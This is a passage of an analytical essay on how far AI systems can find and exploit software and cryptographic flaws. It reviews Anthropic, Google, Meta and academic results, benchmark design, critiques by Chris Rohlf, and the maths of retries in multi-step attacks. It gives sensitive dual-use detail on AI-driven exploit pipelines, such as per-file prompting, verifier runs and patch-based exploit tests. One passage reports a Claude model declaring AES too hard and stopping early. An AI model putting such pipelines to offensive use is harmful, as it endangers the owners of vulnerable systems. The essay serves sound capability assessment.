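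DARPA announced the final results of a later contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025. The seven finalists combined language models with fuzzers and other older tools. Their systems searched about 54 million lines of real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws, a much more realistic target than the simplified programs of 2016. They found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of these, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. No human team took part, so the final did not show how the systems compared with people.

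The number of flaws found by AI rose sharply in 2026. In February Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found about 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software, which people or tests had confirmed. Thomas Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) describes the method as Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic explained it to him. A short script ran Claude once for each source file in a project, each time with the same request to find an exploitable flaw, starting from that file. A second run of Claude then checked each report. Ptacek puts the success rate of the whole process at almost 100%.

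Ptacek, a security researcher, was surprised by how simple this was. He had imagined that such an agent would need fuzzers and other specialised tools, but Carlini used none. Starting from a different file each time gave the model many separate attempts and kept those attempts from converging on the same few ideas. The method also found flaws unrelated to memory handling, including a serious one in Ghost, a popular system for publishing websites.

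Firefox was a harder target, because its maker, Mozilla, employs security specialists and has fuzzed the browser for years. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in one release. In April 2026 Mozilla reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla later rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Its engineers credited the improvement partly to more capable models and partly to their own better methods of directing them and filtering out false reports.

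That second factor helps explain a change of mind among the volunteers who maintain open-source software. In May 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, wrote that the project had not yet seen a single valid security report made with AI help. This was an accurate description of his inbox, as people were sending him whatever a chatbot had produced, often in the hope of a bounty. An exception came in autumn 2025, when a researcher's AI tools found dozens of real defects in curl. Stenberg stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. That spring he wrote that the worthless reports had largely given way to a flood of submissions, many of them very good.

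Linux kernel maintainers had a similar experience. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior, said in March 2026 that AI-written reports had been obviously wrong until about a month earlier but were now real, and that he did not know what had changed. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, said they had increased from two or three a week two years earlier to five to ten a day in 2026, and that most of the 2026 reports were correct.

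The maintainers' earlier complaints were a biased sample for judging whether AI could find flaws, because they showed what careless people did with it. The same models might have done better with a second run to check each report, as in Carlini's process. But the improvement in early 2026 was so sudden that better checking alone is not the obvious explanation.

### Why known patterns were enough

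Ptacek, who found and exploited security flaws for a living for 15 years, argued in March 2026 that it would be hard to design a problem better suited to a language model than finding such flaws. He was writing after the Opus 4.6 results and before the large Firefox release.

His first reason is that most flaws belong to kinds that specialists have already catalogued, such as using a piece of memory after releasing it or miscalculating a size. A researcher looks for code that fits one of these patterns and then works out whether an attacker's input can reach it. A language model has learned these patterns, along with a vast amount of source code and how its parts connect, and searching for matches is the kind of work such models do best.

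Success is also testable, as it is with the cheaply checkable tasks in programming, so an agent can keep trying until an exploit works.

Ptacek's last reason is that experts were scarce. Flaws are often found in dull parts of a program that handle data from outside. People who wanted to break into browsers once had to learn in detail how computers store and draw fonts, because the font code was complicated and exposed to attackers. Few people had the skill and patience for such study, and those who did worked on valuable targets like browsers. Routers, printers and hospital systems were protected partly because nobody good enough had looked at them. An agent can study all of these at once, for as long as someone pays for the computing.

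Ptacek estimated that researchers had been spending 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on enormous jigsaw puzzles. If he is roughly right, the argument from creativity is mistaken in assuming that a flaw must be new to the world. A flaw only has to be something the program's author overlooked, and most are not new. Big Sleep, for example, found its flaw in SQLite by searching for variants of problems that people had already fixed.

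This explanation of the 500 flaws is hindsight, but Ptacek also made a forecast. He expected agents to drastically change the practice and economics of exploit development within a few months, and thought that a large part of serious vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, would be pointing an agent at some code and asking for zero-days. The Firefox figures came out the following month, and by November the head of Britain's NCSC was describing hundreds of fixes in single updates. The forecast about finding flaws has held up well. The Firefox result goes a little beyond the explanation, because few programs had received more expert attention than a major browser, and it still had hundreds of flaws.

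Ptacek tried his ideas out on other experienced researchers for a week, and none disagreed about the direction of the change. One, at a large software company, thought it would be harder than he suggested because modern systems surround risky code with several layers of protection. Exploits might therefore remain difficult to write even after flaws became easy to find. This researcher also expected the best results to come from combining agents with formal methods and program analysis, neither of which Carlini had used.

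### Techniques that nobody has written down

Another of the researchers, whom Ptacek calls the smartest he knows, accepted that agents would produce working zero-days in practically everything, but thought they would do it by varying well-documented themes. Much of what experts do has never been written down, and it was not yet clear whether agents could reproduce any of it. Ptacek found this reassuring because it left some room for people at the very highest level.

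This claim is much smaller than the one 72% of Bugcrowd's hackers had made, because it covers only exceptional work and leaves nearly all of the ordinary work to AI. When Mozilla announced the 271 Firefox fixes, it said that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla meant this as good news for defenders, who might otherwise have faced flaws that no person could anticipate. The remark seems to fit the smaller claim, but it is about how difficult the bugs were for people, not how the model found them. Elite researchers use undocumented techniques too, so the model could have found the bugs by familiar methods or by new ones.

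Outsiders cannot easily test directly whether AI can rediscover secret techniques, because they do not know what the secrets are. It is easier to test whether AI only produces variations on published techniques. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message, suits this test because academic researchers publish their attacks, so other experts can compare a new attack with all the earlier published ones.

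Two such attacks appeared in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but had not settled whether anyone could find one. The model found one, and the whole attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from someone who was not an expert on lattices. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

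The other attack was on AES, the standard method of encrypting data. AES scrambles its input in ten rounds or more, and researchers study weaker versions with fewer. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The faster attack still has no practical use, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages that the attacker chose.

Claude itself was pessimistic at the start of the AES work, ending its first runs with messages that AES was "just genuinely hard" and that there was nothing easy to find. An Anthropic researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are impossible and therefore don't try. The researcher sent a few more messages with encouragement but no technical advice, and within about a week Claude produced the new attack, showing that its sincere-sounding and well-informed assessment had been wrong.

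Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed both results the next day in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). He thought the HAWK attack was important and the AES attack was a small step beyond work from 2013. He in effect agreed with Ptacek's friend about novelty, writing that the HAWK attack did not invent fundamentally new mathematics and "simply extends a bunch of tools that were lying around", which somebody had at last applied thoroughly.

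So the claim survived July, but Green's explanation gives little reason for comfort. He said that public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, depends on a handful of mathematical problems that people believe are hard. In his view, too few people had studied these problems, even the old ones, to be certain that no good attacks remained. This is the same point Ptacek made about scarce attention in software. Green concluded that there was "a lot of fertile ground for AIs to make real progress", even without becoming more original. He was more optimistic about ciphers like AES, because breaking their messy design would take groundbreaking intuition, which he had not yet seen from AI.

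In November Anthropic published a further result, an attack on structured lattices, which are the basis of several new American standards meant to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) attributes the result to work with unreleased Claude models. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, explains that the attack would need a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and vastly more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest settings. Older attacks need less computation, but the running time of this one grows more slowly. If *n* is the size of each structured part of the lattice, and the number of parts stays fixed, the running time grows only as *n* to the power of a multiple of log *n*. Security would therefore increase with *n* much more slowly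 than experts had believed.

This is the best published evidence against the idea that AI can only produce variations on what people have documented, because it contradicts a general belief rather than just improving a record. It is not decisive, because CIRG assessed what the attack would cost but did not discuss how much its methods differ from earlier ones.

A potentially more serious finding came on 5 December 2026, when the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reported that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. AI was already finding programming errors in cryptographic software, but these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the new quantum-resistant standards, are unrelated to the November lattice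 result and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies nevertheless plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

The American government had confirmed the main point three days earlier. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies (2026) acknowledged discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA used stronger words in a separate release, quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), which called the discoveries "a significant threat" when taken together with quantum computers. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), specialists said on 3 December that they had no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

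Neither the companies nor the government have named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that they also have not explained whether the discoveries break these algorithms completely or only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind them. Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. In their statement, they credit "researchers" who were testing models, but do not say how much of the work the models did or whether the two companies found the same weaknesses.

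The claim of Ptacek's friend can't be judged without the missing methods. Two companies made such finds within a few months, in mathematics that experts had studied for years. Green's argument about unexplored ground would lead one to expect this, and if it explains the finds, the models may have used only known tools. The finds are equally compatible with an idea that no person had thought of. The announcement does make it very hard to maintain that AI helps only with flaws in code and not with flaws in the mathematics beneath it. Whether AI can go beyond documented techniques will remain uncertain at least until cryptographers outside the two companies can read the attacks.

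## What a low test score or a flawed demonstration can show

Other ceiling claims rest on experiments that do not support them. Language models fail most of a set of security tasks, and readers conclude that AI cannot do such work, even though the score depends on the test conditions as well as on the model. Or researchers announce that a model can do something alarming, a critic finds a serious fault in the experiment, and readers conclude that AI is nowhere near doing it. The fault removes a reason to believe the result, but it does not show that the result is false.

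Both mistakes were easy to make in April 2024. On April 18, researchers at Meta published a benchmark on which language models did badly at exploiting software flaws. On April 21, the security engineer Chris Rohlf published a sharp and mostly correct criticism of a paper reporting that GPT-4 had exploited real software flaws.

### Meta's test

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, measured several risks of language models, including their ability to exploit flawed programs. Most of the test programs came from a random generator, so that no model could have memorised them, and each was about 100 lines long. The generator also produced a winning input for every program, which proved that the task was possible. There were four kinds of task:

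- finding a piece of text that meets a list of conditions, with a score for the share of conditions met;
- SQL injection, which means slipping a command into a database query, scored 1 or 0;
- buffer overflow, which means writing past the end of a reserved area of memory, with 0.5 for changing the neighbouring value and 1.0 for changing it to the right number;
- a more varied set of memory flaws, scored 1 or 0.

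Most models scored 0 on SQL injection, though GPT-4 scored 20%, and most also scored 0 on buffer overflow. Bhatt and colleagues carefully limited their conclusion to the systems of the day, writing that language models were not likely to disrupt attack and defence "in their present states". They also found that models that were better at coding did better at exploitation, and they expected scores to rise as general coding ability improved.

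The test conditions were harsher than a reader would guess from the conclusion. The model received the whole program and had to reply with a single string in a fixed format, without writing out any reasoning. It could not run the program to test its answer. To pass the overflow tests, it had to get the length of the input exactly right on the first try. A human specialist would normally find that length by trying an input, looking at the memory and adjusting.

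### What Project Naptime changed

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, ran the two kinds of memory test again. They used Project Naptime, the forerunner of the Big Sleep agent that later found the flaw in SQLite. Naptime let a model reason at length before answering. It also supplied a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter for exact calculations and a debugger, which shows what is in a program's memory as it runs. The model had up to 16 steps to try inputs and react to the results, and a separate program checked whether the attack had worked. Naptime made as many as 20 independent attempts at each task. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would explore several ideas within one attempt, but this was very inefficient.

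They announced that the top score had risen from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflow and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the varied memory flaws. The 1.00 belonged to GPT-4 Turbo, a model that Meta had also tested, so a better model cannot explain it. Glazunov and Brand also published scores for the intermediate steps, from which one can work out how much each change contributed. These are GPT-4 Turbo's:

| Conditions | Buffer overflow | Varied memory flaws (corrected) |
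|---|---|---|
| One attempt, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 20 attempts, Meta's prompt | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| One attempt with Naptime | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 20 attempts with Naptime | 1.00 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflow, most of the improvement came from the tools and written reasoning. Repetition alone brought the score to only 0.20, and every success was a half-mark for changing the neighbouring value. Naptime introduced the tools and written reasoning together, so the experiment does not show how much each helped.

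The second column needs explanation because the scores of 0.24 and 0.76 are not directly comparable. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, and the 0.24 appears to belong to another model. Glazunov and Brand also added a detector that exposes hidden memory errors, which alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score to 0.32. They then found that many of the programs had an unintended and much easier way to cause a crash. Removing it lowered the 0.76 to 0.55. The table gives the corrected figures, all with the detector on.

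On these tests, neither the tools nor repeated attempts did much alone, but together they doubled the score. The effect was even clearer for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without tools, it scored 0.27 after one attempt and 0.32 after 20. With tools, it scored 0.22 after one attempt and 0.58 after 20. Apparently the tools let it try different things, and without them it mostly solved or failed the same tasks each time.

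Weak models could make little use of Naptime. After 20 attempts at the buffer overflow test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 with it and 0.19 without it. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored only 0.26, partly because Meta's prompt did not mention that the program contained a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, the score rose to 0.72.

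Anyone who had read Meta's scores as the limit of GPT-4 Turbo's ability was proved wrong within two months. Meta's own conclusion still held, and Glazunov and Brand agreed with it in substance, writing that these tools needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. Each test program was certain to contain a flaw, and it was always clear where the model's input went, whereas much of the difficulty in real research lies in finding the right place to look.

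Bhatt and colleagues were less careful about what success would mean. They wrote that if models could reliably solve the tests, this would indicate "a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities". GPT-4 Turbo came close to reliably solving the buffer overflow tests, but Glazunov and Brand described what they had seen as "admittedly rather basic". The low scores had made the models look worse than they were, but a high score also showed less than the test's designers had expected.

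### Counting repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 20, this is 64%. Researchers could therefore accurately report the same model's success rate on a task as 5% if they allow one attempt or 64% if they allow 20.

Counting the best of many attempts is fair when the user can recognise a success without already knowing the answer and failures do little harm. Both conditions hold for someone attacking a private copy of a program, because the exploit visibly works or doesn't, and nobody else notices the failures. Counting this way is misleading if a researcher uses an answer key to pick the one good reply out of twenty, or if a single failure would crash the target or alert its owners. Either way, a comparison should give both sides the same number of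 attempts, so the rows of the table are more informative than the announced jump from 0.05 to 1.00.

The formula is also wrong when *p* is an average over different tasks. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half has an average *p* of 0.5. The formula predicts that it will solve 97% of them within five attempts, but it will still solve only half. Gemini 1.5 Pro without tools was an extreme example. With *p* = 0.27, the formula predicts almost 100% after 20 attempts, but the model reached only 32%. Real collections always mix easy and hard tasks, so applying the formula to an average score gives an upper limit on the share solved.

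### Low scores in programming

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues published the benchmark SWE-bench in October 2023. It consists of 2,294 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects, and a solution counts if it passes the project's own tests. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96%.

As in Meta's test, the models had to answer in one go. Each received the report and some files that a search program had picked, and wrote the whole change without running any code. When the researchers gave Claude 2 the files that the human programmers had actually edited, its score rose to 4.8%. In spring 2024, several of the same researchers built an agent that could search, edit and run the code. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the tasks when it answered in one go and 12.5% as an agent.

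Some of the tasks were also unfair. In August 2024 OpenAI paid professional programmers to review a sample of them. The programmers rejected about two-thirds, often because the report was too vague or because the tests would have failed a correct solution. The 500 tasks that remained became SWE-bench Verified, the version most developers have since used to report their results. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. These scores are not directly comparable with the original 1.96%, and memorised solutions may have inflated them, but no plausible correction would bring them close to 1.96%.

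Better models account for most of the later rise. The maintainers of SWE-bench also test every model in the same simple agent, which has little more than a command line. With that agent, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solves about 22% of the 500 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solves about 74%. Better models therefore more than tripled the score with the elicitation held fixed, after better elicitation had earlier multiplied one model's score by nearly ten.

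A score of zero can be even less informative than a low one. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) tested models on programming-contest problems, and former medallists helped analyse the results. In June 2025 the best model solved 53% of the medium problems at the first attempt and none of the hard ones. The paper concluded that a significant gap remained between models and elite humans, "particularly in areas demanding novel insights".

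In the same month, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) reported much more favorable results. It compared the best of five submissions with the medal thresholds of past contests. By this measure OpenAI's o4-mini, which had scored zero on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, reached gold-medal level on past World Finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams. However, its success rate on single attempts was low, and old contest problems may have been in its training data, a problem LiveCodeBench Pro was designed to avoid.

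Three months later, at the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 of the contest's new problems within the time limit, and a Google system solved 10. The best human team solved 11. OpenAI's first submission was correct for 11 of the problems, and the other one took nine submissions. OpenAI used GPT-5 together with an unreleased model that also chose which answers to submit, so the result combines better models with better elicitation, and their separate contributions are unknown.

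The zero was close to what o4-mini's rating predicted. LiveCodeBench Pro rates models on the scale that the contest site Codeforces uses for people. On that scale, the chance that a contestant rated *R* solves a problem rated *D* is about 1/(1 + 10^((*D* − *R*)/400)). The hard problems were rated above 3,000 and o4-mini was rated 2,116. The formula gives it a chance of about 0.6% on a problem rated exactly 3,000, and less on anything harder. A model rated 1,500 would also have scored zero, so the zero was little evidence of how far away success was. Google later reported ratings on the same benchmark of 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, and 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. The formula predicts that Gemini 3.1 Pro would solve about a third of problems rated 3,000.

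### Better models or better elicitation

A tester has to keep the model fixed, as Glazunov and Brand did, to credit a gain to elicitation, and has to keep the tools, instructions, attempts and budget fixed to credit it to the model. Many published comparisons do neither. The security company Forescout found that 93% of the models it tested in 2025 failed at developing exploits, and that half of those it tested a year later could produce working ones without human help. But the list of models had changed, and the later tests included single prompts, an agent framework called RAPTOR and Forescout's own additions to it. The progress was real, but these figures don't show what caused it.

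A claim about what a model cannot do may fail within weeks if it depends on poor elicitation, which anyone can fix without waiting for a new model. The claim is more likely to hold, at least until the next model arrives, if the model had good tools, a large budget and many attempts.

Researchers kept publishing low scores from tests without tools. In *Good News for Script Kiddies*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) took five well-known teaching exercises on exploitation and renamed everything in the code so that models could not rely on memory. None of the five models they tested produced a working exploit. A second language model criticised each answer for up to 15 rounds, but the two models only exchanged text, without running the exploit. In one exercise, every attempt used the wrong padding size, and a debugger would have shown the correct one.

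In May 2025, nearly a year after Naptime, Jin and colleagues concluded that "current LLMs pose limited immediate risk for exploit generation". The strongest model they had tried was GPT-4o, which usually made only one or two mistakes per exploit, and three of the others were small models that run on an ordinary computer. They acknowledged that they had not tested the models trained to reason at length that OpenAI and DeepSeek released during the study. Their result was good evidence about GPT-4o answering without tools, but not about the best systems an attacker could have used that spring.

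### Fifteen known flaws

The paper that Rohlf criticised in April 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, reported a high score. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) studied flaws that are already public but that some system owners have not yet patched. They collected 15 of these in open-source software, 14 from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and one from an academic paper. They built an agent in 91 lines of code with a terminal, a web browser, a code interpreter and web search.

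When given the catalogue's description of a flaw, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and two free vulnerability scanners exploited none, although some of the flaws were of kinds the scanners could not handle. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one, or 7%. It correctly identified the flaw in a third of the cases but usually could not exploit it. Fang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability", an ability that appears suddenly in larger models, and that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it.

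A flaw counts toward the 87% if any of five attempts to exploit it succeeded. The average success rate per attempt was 40%, and at that rate the formula gives 92% after five attempts. The actual figure was a little lower because the agent never succeeded with two flaws. One was in a website whose menus it could not operate, and the other's description was in Chinese. If one treats those two as impossible, the formula fits the other 13 well. Counting the best of five is reasonable here because failed attacks on websites usually do no visible harm and attackers can try again.

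### Rohlf's criticism

Rohlf had already reviewed an earlier paper by the same group, in which GPT-4 broke into 11 of 15 practice websites without being told what flaws they had. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, Rohlf (2024) objected in February that free tools had been doing this for many years, and that the paper did not compare the agent with any of them. He also pointed to the group's trial on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and badly maintained. The agent found one flaw, which was harmless. Rohlf wrote that nothing in the results convinced him of a significant new development "just yet".

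The April paper did include a comparison with scanners, but in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) Rohlf reported a more serious problem: working exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws were already on the internet. Most were a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to them. The agent could search the web, so it could have found and copied them. Rohlf suggested a better test, which would give the model only the description and no internet access. When he tried this on one flaw, GPT-4 failed because the description left out a necessary detail.

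Most of Rohlf's claims are about the paper, and most of those are right. The experiment could not distinguish between writing an exploit and looking one up. Fang and colleagues had not released the agent's logs, so nobody could use them to settle the matter, and they had withheld their instructions to the agent at OpenAI's request. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training, so it could not have memorised exploits for those, but the agent could still have found them through a web search. The fall from 87% to 7% without the description fits Rohlf's explanation as well as the paper's, because the agent also wouldn't have known what to search for. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need about 30 minutes per flaw, which suggests that the tasks were fairly easy.

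Rohlf's explanation probably does not cover everything. He found public exploits for only 11 flaws, and GPT-4 exploited 13, so it exploited at least two for which he had found none. Detailed descriptions may have helped it with those. His title also denies more than his argument supports. An agent that finds a published exploit, adapts it and runs it successfully against a target has exploited a known flaw on its own, and many human attackers work this way. The paper did not show that GPT-4 could create the exploit.

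Rohlf himself blamed GPT-4's two failures on the elicitation and thought they were easy to fix. He asked the model about the Chinese description and got a detailed explanation, and he expected better browser software to deal with the menus. He therefore believed that the model could have done better than the paper reported.

His statements about the models of the day were narrower than his titles. He wrote that there was "still little evidence" that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities. This was true in April 2024. Naptime's results two months later came from small artificial programs, and Big Sleep did not find its flaw in SQLite until that autumn. He did not say there when the evidence might appear or give a reason why it never would.

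Rohlf's claims about policy are the weakest. He wrote that such papers reinforce a "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for security and must be controlled, and that this was untrue of current models. But people who want to control AI are mostly worried about future models, and a review of one experiment with GPT-4 contains almost no information about those. He also asserted that language models help defenders by "orders of magnitude" more than attackers. He gave no measurement to support this, although his main complaint about the paper was its lack of evidence. Attackers and defenders have both gained a great deal since then, and the ratio is still unknown. His call for openness was more reasonable, since publishing the logs would have resolved most of the dispute.

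Within two days, the review's criticism of 15 test cases had become part of a verdict on language models in general. Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, recommended the review to readers of Dailydave, a mailing list for security specialists, the day after it appeared. Another subscriber replied that what matters is whether people can patch faster than attackers can write exploits, and expected that they could not. In a follow-up, *Re* (2024), Koshy set this question aside as "probably an independent issue" and compared AI's current state to the Hindenburg, the airship that burned in 1937. Koshy also recommended a paper arguing that GPT-4 could not reason.

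### Eighteen Firefox patches

Two years later, Anthropic ran a test close to the one Rohlf had asked for. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave six Claude models 18 recent security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. A patch shows which lines of code have changed, and an attacker can often work out the flaw from those changes. Each model also had copies of the program from before and after the fix, but no internet access, no description of the flaw and no example of an input that triggers it.

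A model first had to crash the old version but not the new one, which proved that it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a random secret from a file the program could not access. Each stage allowed three attempts of up to three million tokens each. Claude Mythos Preview caused the crash for 14 of the 18 patches and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours.

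The older models had the same tools and budget, so the differences between them come from the models:

| Model | Crashes (of 18) | Working exploits (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |

Opus 4.5 was only about six months old at the time. A single success was enough for these counts, but Xiao and colleagues also ran the crash stage 50 times per flaw for the three best models. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 runs on seven of the flaws, and Opus 4.8 on only one. They did not run a similar series for complete exploits, so how reliably the model builds them is unknown.

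They also tested 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. The models received Microsoft's short notice about each flaw and the old and new versions of the software, but again had no network access. All the flaws were newer than the models' training data. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, for about $2,000 each, and no other model produced any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it built a full exploit for one in Microsoft's lowest category.

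This test avoids the main fault Rohlf found in 2024, since a model without internet access cannot copy a published exploit. The Firefox task was easier than the one he proposed in one important respect, because a patch points to the faulty code and a description may not. It was much harder in other respects. The exploits Rohlf found in 2024 were mostly a few lines long, whereas few people have the skill to attack a browser's JavaScript engine. Xiao and colleagues attacked that engine by itself, without the complete browser's further layers of protection. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

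*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, an April 2026 blog post by a security specialist, describes the same change, an "immense jump" in exploitation ability over the previous three or four months. By then, anyone who had read Rohlf's review as a forecast was badly out of date. The review was as accurate as before, because it concerned an experiment with GPT-4, and what models did in 2026 can't show that GPT-4 wrote its own exploits in 2024.

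The later success does not make the earlier paper's evidence any stronger either, though people still cite the paper as if it did. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) presents the 87% as a demonstration that agents can exploit real software on their own, and calls the change from older methods "qualitative". The passage does not mention the web search or the fall to 7%. It also says commercial scanners failed on the same flaws, but the two scanners were free, open-source tools. The survey's conclusion was true by the time it appeared, but it could have cited much better evidence.

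### What Rohlf wrote later

Rohlf does not seem to have returned to the two reviews. His website, *Root Cause*, lists several later essays, up to November 2025, and none is described as a reassessment. But his view of the models did change. In February 2025 he tried one of OpenAI's reasoning models on a piece of flawed code and called such models "a game changer" for analysing code, even without an agent.

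He made his fullest later statement in *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, which he wrote in August 2025 for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He now accepted that the best models could write exploits for simple flaws in web applications, often with only small corrections from a person. His reason was that most flaws are variants of known ones, and Ptacek gave the same reason the following March. But he wrote that current models could not generate exploits "in a zero-shot manner" for complicated memory flaws, such as those in browsers. By this he meant in a single reply, without examples or further help. He added that a model might first need to run the program and observe it.

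This is a better claim about the limits of AI than those in the 2024 titles, because it specifies the kind of flaw and the elicitation. The Firefox result does not refute it, since Mythos Preview worked as an agent with a command line and millions of tokens. But the claim is weak evidence of what attackers can do, because they can use agents too, and Naptime had been public for more than a year by August 2025.

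The rest of his 2024 claim, about novel vulnerabilities, was out of date by January 2026. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 found a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, and other agents then wrote exploits for it. No exploit for this flaw existed, so the agents could not have copied one. Heelan has worked on automatic exploit generation since 2009, but had never seen the approach GPT-5.2 used in the hardest version of the task and could not find it described online. Heelan suspected that some specialists already knew it but had not written it down.

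## The argument that AI cannot carry out a long attack from start to finish

An AI system that can find a flaw and write an exploit for it may still be unable to attack a company by itself. An attacker also has to learn the layout of the network, break into a first machine, steal passwords, move to other machines and find the data worth taking. A mistake at any stage can end the attempt. The argument is that small errors accumulate, so a system that is good at single steps will still fail at a long sequence of them unless a skilled person stays involved to correct the errors.

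### How errors accumulate

If an attack consists of *n* consecutive steps and a system succeeds at each one with probability *p*, whatever happened at the earlier steps, its chance of completing the attack is *p*ⁿ. AISI's best-known simulated attack has 32 steps. A system that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete 3% of its attempts at an attack of that length. At 97% per step it would complete 38%, and at 99% it would complete 72%.

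This formula treats every failure as final, but an agent can often see that a command has not worked and try something else. If it gets *r* retries at each step, and every try has the same chance *p*, it gets through a step with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ʳ⁺¹. Raising that number to the power *n* gives the chance of a complete attack. For 32 steps the results are:

| Success per try | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
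|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 97% | 38% | 97% | 99.9% |

A system that fails one try in five but can retry each step twice is more likely to finish than one that fails one try in a hundred and cannot recover. Using a *p* measured on single attempts to calculate *p*ⁿ therefore badly underestimates how often an agent that notices its own mistakes will finish.

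The formula also explains why such a limit can seem firm and then disappear within months. Suppose a tester gives each new model ten attempts at the 32 steps, without retries, and records only complete attacks. If the first model succeeds at 80% of steps, the tester has less than a 1% chance of seeing a complete attack. The next model makes half as many errors, succeeding at 90% of steps, but the chance is still only 29%, so the tester will probably report another zero. If a third model succeeds at 97% of steps, the chance rises to 99%, and the models' steady improvement will probably look sudden in the tester's results.

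The calculation's weakness is its assumption that steps are independent and equally hard, which can mislead in both directions. A model might always succeed at 31 of the steps but succeed at the remaining one only 3% of the time. Its overall success rate would be about 3%, the same as that of a model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of the 32 steps, but learning one new skill would raise the first model's rate to almost 100%.

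A model's success rate per step can also vary between runs. If a model makes no mistakes in half of its runs and succeeds at 80% of steps in the other half, it averages 90% per step, but it completes about half of its attacks instead of the 3% expected if every step in every run had a 90% chance. On the other hand, errors can do lasting damage. An agent that locks itself out of an account, or forgets which passwords it has found, has a worse chance at every later step.

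### What officials wrote

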